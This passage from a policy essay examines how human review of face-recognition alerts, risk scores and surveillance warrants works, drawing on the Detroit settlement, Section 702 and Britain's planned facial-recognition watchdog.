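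Reviewers can also help each other by talking. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* discusses work by Dowsett and Burton in which people matched faces better in pairs than alone. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which a second person reviews the first one's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. A parallel check better prevents one reviewer's decision from influencing the other's, and they can discuss the match once both have written down an answer, but it doubles the staff time. The rules must also specify what happens when the reviewers disagree, since at Romford either officer could start a stop. The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately but doesn't specify how much of each other's work they may see.

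### Planting known false alerts

Airport security already tests its screeners with planted errors. Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of real luggage and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends it for keeping reviewers alert, but gives no figures on how well it works.

For face matching, an agency could add false alerts to those its reviewers check, using pairs of photographs that it knows show two different people. This is the most direct way to measure the share of wrong alerts each reviewer accepts. It would also make false alerts more common, and people miss them partly because they are rare. In London, adding one per deployment would raise the share of false alerts from about 0.6 per cent to about 9 per cent.

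Measuring an individual reviewer's catch rate takes many planted alerts. An officer who caught 15 out of 30 could have a true catch rate between about 32 and 68 per cent, so an agency would have to pool results across a team or test officers in training sessions as well. The planted pairs must also be convincing look-alikes, because officers will catch obvious mismatches and their scores will overstate how well they catch real errors.

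A false alert planted to test officers during a live deployment takes their attention from real alerts, and the software must reveal the test before anyone radios a description to colleagues. Officers who know about the tests may start rejecting every doubtful alert, so the agency must also count the correct alerts they reject. Volunteers on a test watchlist would supply alerts known to be correct by walking past the camera, as British Transport Police's policy allows.

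### Explanations and scores

Participants in a study by Buçinca and colleagues followed the AI in 64 per cent of the cases where it was wrong, even though they had explanations, which should help a reviewer spot faulty reasoning. People seem to take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and wrong recommendations did the most damage when they came with simple, easily understood explanations.

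The type of explanation shown to reviewers matters. In a tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), written reasoning made people more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, while highlighting within the text had no significant effect. Perhaps highlighting leads people to check the source, and written reasoning gives them an argument to agree with. If so, a link to the two conflicting records would help a border officer more than a fluent account of why a traveller is suspicious.

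Showing reviewers a similarity score can also help. Mueller and colleagues showed one group the software's score for each pair of faces and another group only "match" or "mismatch". Only one pair in ten was a mismatch. Sensitivity improved by about the same amount in both groups, but people who saw only the verdict drifted towards saying "match" and missed more of the mismatches. Those who saw the score changed their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold, which is sensible. The software made no errors on these pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a score helps people catch the software's errors.

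This evidence suggests that South Wales Police made a mistake in telling its operators to ignore the score. But a raw score like 0.66 is hard to interpret. Officers could use a track record, such as how many recent alerts with similar scores were correct, ideally at similar places, since an alert in Deptford deserves more trust than one near Leicester Square.

### Minimum times and caseload limits

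Software can keep the "accept" button locked for 30 seconds, or cap the number of alerts one person reviews in a shift. But neither measure ensures that the reviewer uses the time well. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the faces for ten seconds were right 79.8 per cent of the time with the system's help, against 77.6 per cent for those who saw them for two seconds. Without a limit, people usually take five or six seconds. Looking longer at the same two pictures improves accuracy only slightly, so a minimum time helps mainly when the reviewer has something else to look up.

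Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which four groups of three people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and on the kinds of answer the system handled badly. That is a reasonable way to use limited time, but an agency that reviewed only low-scoring matches would never find the mistakes its system made with high confidence, so it should also review a random sample of the others.

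Performance targets can undermine time limits set for review. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients debt notices based on mismatched income data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says many employees processed the notices without proper review because managers rewarded volume over accuracy.

One advantage of a caseload cap is that managers must choose a response when alerts exceed what reviewers can handle properly. They can hire staff, raise the alert threshold or accept a backlog, but someone has to take responsibility for the choice.

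### Reasons for agreeing

According to the EDPS, an operator may have to explain rejecting an output. On its own, that requirement encourages operators to accept outputs, as Beck and colleagues' experiment suggested.

To help catch errors, reviewers should have to give a specific reason whether they accept or reject an alert. "Faces match" only repeats the alert. A useful reason cites something the software did not use, such as a tattoo, a date of birth or a travel record. Reviewers should write the reason before acting, because they may later misremember the evidence. In experiments by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots remembered warning signs that had never been there.

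The effect on accuracy is uncertain, since the available experiments don't directly test requiring reasons for agreeing. The likely problem is that officers will paste the same sentence into every form. An auditor can spot this quickly, and it is evidence that the review is nominal. Writing two sentences takes perhaps a minute, which is manageable for ten alerts in an afternoon but would add almost 1,700 hours a year at the hypothetical border agency with its 100,000 alerts.

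### Requiring other evidence: the Detroit settlement

An agency can also stop relying on the reviewer's eye and forbid action until there is other evidence. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a face match, settled his lawsuit against the city in June 2024. His lawyers' summary, the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, gives the main rules:

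- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face match, or because of a photo line-up that directly follows one.
- They may not hold a line-up based only on a face match unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime.
- They must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour.
- They must audit every case since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

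The settlement also requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers when they have used the technology as evidence, and a federal court can enforce the terms for four years, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that police must notify a prosecutor if the audit finds an arrest made without independent evidence.

The line-up rule is the most useful part because it addresses the risk that a witness's choice will copy the software's. A detective now needs evidence that would point to the suspect even without the search, such as phone location data. The police told Michigan Public that after Williams's arrest they had introduced a policy with three independent sign-offs, but three people approving the same photograph may add little. If that policy was already in force in 2023, it did not prevent the case of a heavily pregnant woman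 who said police had wrongly accused her of carjacking.

The settlement's record so far is good, but it comes mostly from the police. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) counts no searches in violation of policy in 2025 up to 28 December, but police ran very few searches. Lengel's *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down* (2026) reports 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and puts the fall since 2023 at 91 per cent, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The nine included searches for three murders, three aggravated assaults and two robberies, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. A police spokesperson told the local news site BridgeDetroit in April 2026 that the audit was complete but could not immediately summarise its findings.

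Searches may have fallen because detectives stopped running those without enough justification, which is the rule's purpose. Detectives may also have stopped running useful searches because the conditions were too much trouble to meet. It's impossible to say how much the rule hindered investigations without knowing how many serious cases went unsolved for lack of a search. But the rule does protect innocent people without depending on a reviewer's skill at comparing faces.

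### Scaling review to the consequence

Applying Detroit's rule to every minor approach by an official would be wasteful. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues propose sorting police uses of biometrics into low, medium and high risk, with stricter requirements for the more intrusive and harmful ones. An agency could set the strictness of its reviews by risk in the same way. The figures in the following example are illustrative.

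| | Short conversation | Arrest | Place on a no-fly list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check | One officer compares the images, height, age and marks | A second officer checks identity and whether the person is still wanted | Two analysts write separate assessments without seeing the score; a senior official outside the team decides |
| Time | 30 seconds | 15 minutes | 10 hours for each analyst |
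| Evidence beyond the alert | None, if the images and details agree | A document or fingerprint, plus a live warrant or other evidence of the offence | Two sources that depend neither on the software nor on each other |
| If reviewers are unsure | Let the person pass | Let the person go | Leave the name off |

Suppose software at a station raises 1,000 alerts, half of them correct. The officer at the screen performs as well as the best reviewer in the signal detection table, accepting 84 per cent of correct alerts and 16 per cent of wrong ones. Officers then speak to 420 people who are on the list and 80 who are not. Those 80 mistaken stops may be tolerable if each is a polite conversation of a minute or two, but 80 wrongful arrests would not be. If an identity check then clears 99 of every 100 people who are not on the list and confirms 99 of every 100 who are, officers make about 416 correct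 arrests and one wrongful one.

The no-fly list is harder to review, even with evidence of the same quality, because reviewers have to predict who will attack an aircraft, and real attackers are rare. If software picks out 1,000 names and ten are real threats, a check as good as the fingerprint one would pass about ten real threats and ten innocent people, so half the list would be wrong. A second, independent source of the same quality would remove nearly all the innocent people, but a report that only repeats what the first informant said would remove none. Evidence about intentions is almost never as good as a fingerprint, so an actual list would contain more mistakes.

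Reviewing 1,000 names this way takes 20,000 analyst hours, or about 12 people working for a year. An agency that doesn't have the staff for that should put forward fewer names, starting with those for which it already has evidence from outside the software.

Some cases call for exceptions. If the person on the list is a missing child, officers should probably start a conversation even when they are unsure, because a mistaken approach does little harm. If an analyst fears an attack today, ten hours is too long to wait. The agency could refuse that one boarding after a quick check by two people and begin the full review at once. The refusal would lapse after, say, 48 hours unless the review supported it.

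## Authorisation, audit and the power to stop a system

Even a well-equipped reviewer examines only one alert or one name at a time. Other people decide whether an agency may run the system, inspect its records afterwards, and can sometimes make the agency stop using it. Like the reviewer, they may either check the agency's work or merely approve it, and they depend on what the agency shows them.

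### A minister, then a judge

A British intelligence agency that wants to intercept someone's calls applies to a secretary of state. The minister has to decide that the warrant is proportionate and necessary for a purpose the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows. A judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews the decision before the warrant takes effect. This "double lock" also applies to bulk warrants. In an urgent case the minister can act first, and the commissioner has three working days to approve the warrant or end it.

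Commissioners apply the principles of judicial review, by which English courts check whether public bodies act lawfully. While Parliament was debating the Act, critics feared that commissioners would ask only whether the minister had been irrational. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads them, said in 2018 guidance that they would go further. His annual reports list thousands of warrants a year and very few refusals.

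A commissioner can judge a warrant only on the information in the application. MI5, the domestic security service, kept intercepted data for years in a computer system without the controls on copying and deletion that its warrants depended on. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the agencies, ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully from late 2014, and that the Home Office had continued to issue warrants without making proper enquiries. The double lock did not reveal the problem because ministers and commissioners had relied on the same assurances.

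Police do not need a warrant to use cameras. In London, a senior officer of the same force authorises each deployment of live facial recognition, which is a weaker check than the authorisation required for a single phone tap.

### A court that usually hears one side

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has eleven federal judges, who normally take week-long turns on duty. To wiretap a particular person inside the United States, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Usually only the government appears before the court. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue in cases that raise new questions.

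From 1979 to 2012 the court approved nearly 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen, which earned it a reputation as a rubber stamp. The federal courts' administrative office now publishes a fuller count, including applications that the government withdrew after learning that a judge would not grant them:

| | Applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Refused in part | Refused in full |
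| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 | 339 | 26 | 9 |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 1,147 | 391 | 50 | 26 |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 985 | 261 | 42 | 30 |

In 2018 the judges of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused 2 per cent of applications outright but changed or refused at least part of 25 per cent. Similarly, the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators in 2013 that its questions had led to substantive changes in 24 per cent of cases over three months.

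A refusal rate can't show how well judges check applications. Suppose an agency's staff propose 1,000 warrants, of which 100 are unjustified. If the agency's lawyers stop 90 of those and the judge refuses the other ten, the refusal rate is 1.1 per cent and no unjustified warrant gets through. If the lawyers stop none and the judge catches only ten, the rate is 1 per cent and 90 unjustified warrants get through. Agreement rates have the same problem. An oversight body could learn more by giving a second judge a random sample of approved applications, along with the agency's underlying files.

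In 2019 the US Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Four different judges had approved them. The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting file for four, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors. The department later said that very few of the errors were material and that none invalidated an order. Judges have little chance of noticing what an application leaves out.

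### The FBI's searches of Section 702 data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies require American companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. Once a year, a court approves a certification with rules on whom the agencies may target and how they may search the messages they collect, but no judge approves the individual targets. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

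When a target writes to an American, the American's messages go into the same database. The FBI can search for that American by name without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. It could also search purely for evidence of a crime until April 2024, when Congress banned most such searches. A court opinion in April 2022 reported more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests and for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, as Locke Step recounts in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*.

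Much of the trouble came from a software default. Until 2021 the FBI's system included Section 702 data in a search unless the agent excluded it, so agents could search it without meaning to. The FBI reversed the default and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Its internal auditors judged 82 per cent of searches compliant before the changes and 96 per cent afterwards. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures into law.

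The number of searches also fell. The FBI reported up to 3.4 million searches about Americans in the year to November 2021, more than half of them from one hacking investigation. It then changed its counting method, and the later totals were 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. FBI director Kash Patel says more than 99 per cent of searches now comply. If that rate holds for searches about Americans, fewer than 75 broke the rules in 2025.

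But auditors can check only searches that the system logs. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of an undisclosed court ruling, which reportedly criticised agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages in broader results without recording this as a search. Those searches would be missing from both the compliance rate and the annual total, so the improvement since 2021 is probably real but smaller than the published figures suggest. Nobody outside the government knows how many searches went unrecorded.

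Locke Step argues that the Page case supports requiring warrants, though it is often cited as proof that judges are a useless check. The inspector general could count the errors because an official had sworn to a written application, whereas a database search leaves only a log entry. The government replies that it has already collected the messages lawfully and needs no second permission to read them. In April 2024 an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

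A cheaper alternative is to review every search. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a bill that passed the House in April 2026 would have had the intelligence director's office do this monthly. At the 2025 rate, that is about 620 searches a month, so a few people could examine each one properly. But they would see only logged searches, and only after the FBI had read the messages.

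### A law that lapsed without stopping anything

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that the power would end unless lawmakers renewed it. In June 2026, the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill, the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

The votes were only partly a judgement on the FBI's record. Locke Step reports that Democrats were refusing to support any extension unless Trump withdrew his acting intelligence director, while 19 Republicans voted no because the bill had no warrant requirement.

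Collection continued after the lapse because the court had approved the year's certifications in March, and the law lets collection run until they expire. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that they will expire on 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, told a hearing in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, but he still wanted a quick renewal because companies might start refusing to comply.

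By early December Congress had not restored the law. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill before Democratic majorities took over in January. Common Dreams reports in *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* that more than two dozen civil liberties groups objected because this would prevent a separate vote on warrants. An expiry date forces a debate, which most surveillance laws do not, but here the agencies could keep collecting for nine more months after the law expired.

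### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Green argues mainly that reviewers can also do harm by making a system look safer than it is. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight, of which 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He says that a token reviewer satisfies the first kind of policy, that officials who use their discretion mostly make decisions worse, and that none of the third kind defines meaningful input precisely.

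Green's main example is a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court had doubts about the score but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. Scores are pointless if they may only support sentences that judges would impose anyway. To improve sentencing, they must change some sentences, and then their errors matter.

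Green also argues that the reviewer takes the blame when the system fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The detective did poor work, but Green thinks the chief and the suppliers bear more of the responsibility because they had chosen software that, by the chief's own account, misidentified people 96 per cent of the time.

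The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a moral crumple zone is a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Accounts of the crash concentrated on their mistakes. Elish points out that the pilots had little practice at flying by hand because of automation, and then had to take control at the hardest moment.

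Police can also cite human review in their defence. In January 2026 officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a search of stored images wrongly linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes, and held him for nearly ten hours. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. The force admitted in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed. If both statements are true, the officers' assessment did not correct the software's error but allowed the force to describe the arrest as a human decision.

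Officers should share responsibility with managers, because people who expect to answer for their decisions seem to check more carefully. An agency could divide responsibility according to who controls what. Officers would answer for the reasons they record, and named managers for the threshold, the watchlist and the time allowed for each alert.

### Evidence before adoption

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm in serious decisions must first write a justification showing that the tool is trustworthy, suits the decision and does not violate fundamental rights. If the agency plans to rely on human reviewers, it must also give evidence that they catch errors and that the tool improves their decisions. The agency then publishes the justification, and may not use the tool until the public has reviewed and approved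 it.

A police force's justification for using live facial recognition might include the share of false alerts that officers reject in a test with planted look-alikes. If officers rejected few of these alerts, the force would have to justify the cameras by the software's accuracy and the street check alone.

Removing the reviewer may be worse than keeping one. Without the staff of the European passenger data units, the police would have received all the matches that those staff rejected. Green accepts that better training and design could help somewhat, and says that simply abandoning human oversight would be the wrong response. But an agency under pressure to cut costs could use his evidence to drop the reviewer and keep the software. His proposal guards against this only if the agency must also justify running the software without a reviewer.

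He is also too pessimistic about some tasks, because much of his evidence concerns predictions and risk scores, which are harder to check than a person's identity. An agency's evidence should therefore be specific to the task.

An agency can't have field evidence about a system it has not yet used, but it could run the software for a trial period without acting on alerts, and use volunteers to measure errors. Public approval is a harder problem, because a majority may happily accept cameras that mostly stop other people. A spy agency also can't publish its justification in full. A committee with security clearance could review it instead, though France's parliamentary intelligence committee endorsed a new algorithm rather than restraining it.

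### Britain's planned watchdog

The British government's plan of November 2026 adopts part of this approach. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a single independent watchdog, a statutory code of practice, and rigorous independent testing of the software for bias by age, gender or race. Green's standard would also require testing the officers.

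Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* says the watchdog will have "the power to pause deployments". The Home Office describes a narrower power. In extreme cases where a force breaks the rules, the watchdog could take enforcement action that might end in a court injunction. On that description, a judge rather than the watchdog would stop the cameras, which could keep running while the case was prepared. The data protection regulator can already order an organisation to stop processing data without going to court first. In 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff attendance.

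Some police forces have so far stopped or held back on their own initiative. Essex Police paused live facial recognition in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, then revised its procedures and said it was confident it could resume. Merseyside Police has held back because it has about 300,000 custody photographs that it should have deleted. Both decisions depended on the force looking for problems and being willing to act on them.

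Outside audits find problems more systematically. The data protection regulator examined five forces and made 107 recommendations in August. It found that forces complied better when using live facial recognition than when searching stored images, and it was also concerned about demographic differences in the algorithm used for those searches. The Home Office says it has tested an unbiased replacement, which forces can adopt from next year. An auditor might also ask Suffolk Constabulary about its summer deployments, which scanned 82,590 faces. The force reported four arrests, two of them during a deployment that produced no alerts.

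William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, warned the government during its consultation against policing as "automated execution of algorithmic outputs", The Stack reported. He welcomed the plan on 17 November, particularly the watchdog's compliance powers. But his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) also lists questions the plan leaves open. They include how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice, whether the watchdog will have enough resources, and which rules will be in the Act and which only in the code.

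Big Brother Watch's main criticism is that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached". English courts take statutory codes into account, and in Bridges the judges examined whether the police had followed one. But a public body can often depart from a code for good reasons, but not from a statutory ban. The criticism would be much weaker if Parliament put the main limits, such as who may be on a watchlist, in the Act itself.

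The campaigners also want the government to halt expansion until the safeguards exist, but it is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. The Home Office can point to results in Croydon, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests in about six months and recorded crime fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the year before. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce it, since the published figure doesn't show what happened in similar areas without cameras.

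The government intends to put the safeguards in the Police Reform Bill, which had not reached Parliament when Webster made his statement. In January the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs that she would phase in her wider police reforms over several years and into the next Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police Reform White Paper Debate* (2026). Until the new law takes effect, forces will work under their own policies, like the one the High Court upheld in April.

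### Notice and appeal

The person under surveillance takes no part in any of these checks and often doesn't know about the surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner must tell someone about an error only if it caused them significant prejudice or harm and telling them is in the public interest. Under the Act, a breach of their human rights is not enough by itself.

Anyone in Britain can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without proving that an agency watched them, and the tribunal can look at secret files. If it does not find in their favour, it normally tells them only that, so they can't tell whether they were watched lawfully or not at all.

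American courts have been stricter about who may sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. Prosecutors must notify defendants if they use evidence from Section 702, but people who are never charged do not get this notice. The warrant requirement that reformers want would protect only Americans.

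Facial recognition is easier to challenge when it leads to a stop, because the person then knows that something happened. Choudhury is claiming damages from two forces, and Shaun Thompson obtained a settlement. Gikay proposes a single place for complaints and redress, which would help people who can't afford a lawyer or don't know which force, supplier or regulator is responsible.

Green doubts that a right to human review after the event achieves much. The person has to know about the decision and ask for the review, the harm has already happened, and the new reviewer may be no better at judging the algorithm than the first. The last point is weaker than the other two, because people who appeal can supply information the software lacked, such as proof of address or an alibi. Appeals also help an agency find errors that its own records would never show.

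The American no-fly list shows how much secrecy can limit an appeal. A passenger whom an airline had turned away could file a complaint, but until 2015 the government would neither confirm nor deny that the person was on the list. A federal judge in Oregon ruled in 2014 that this denied American travellers due process. The government now tells US citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the list, and may give them an unclassified summary of the reasons. It still refuses to confirm or deny whether other foreigners are listed.
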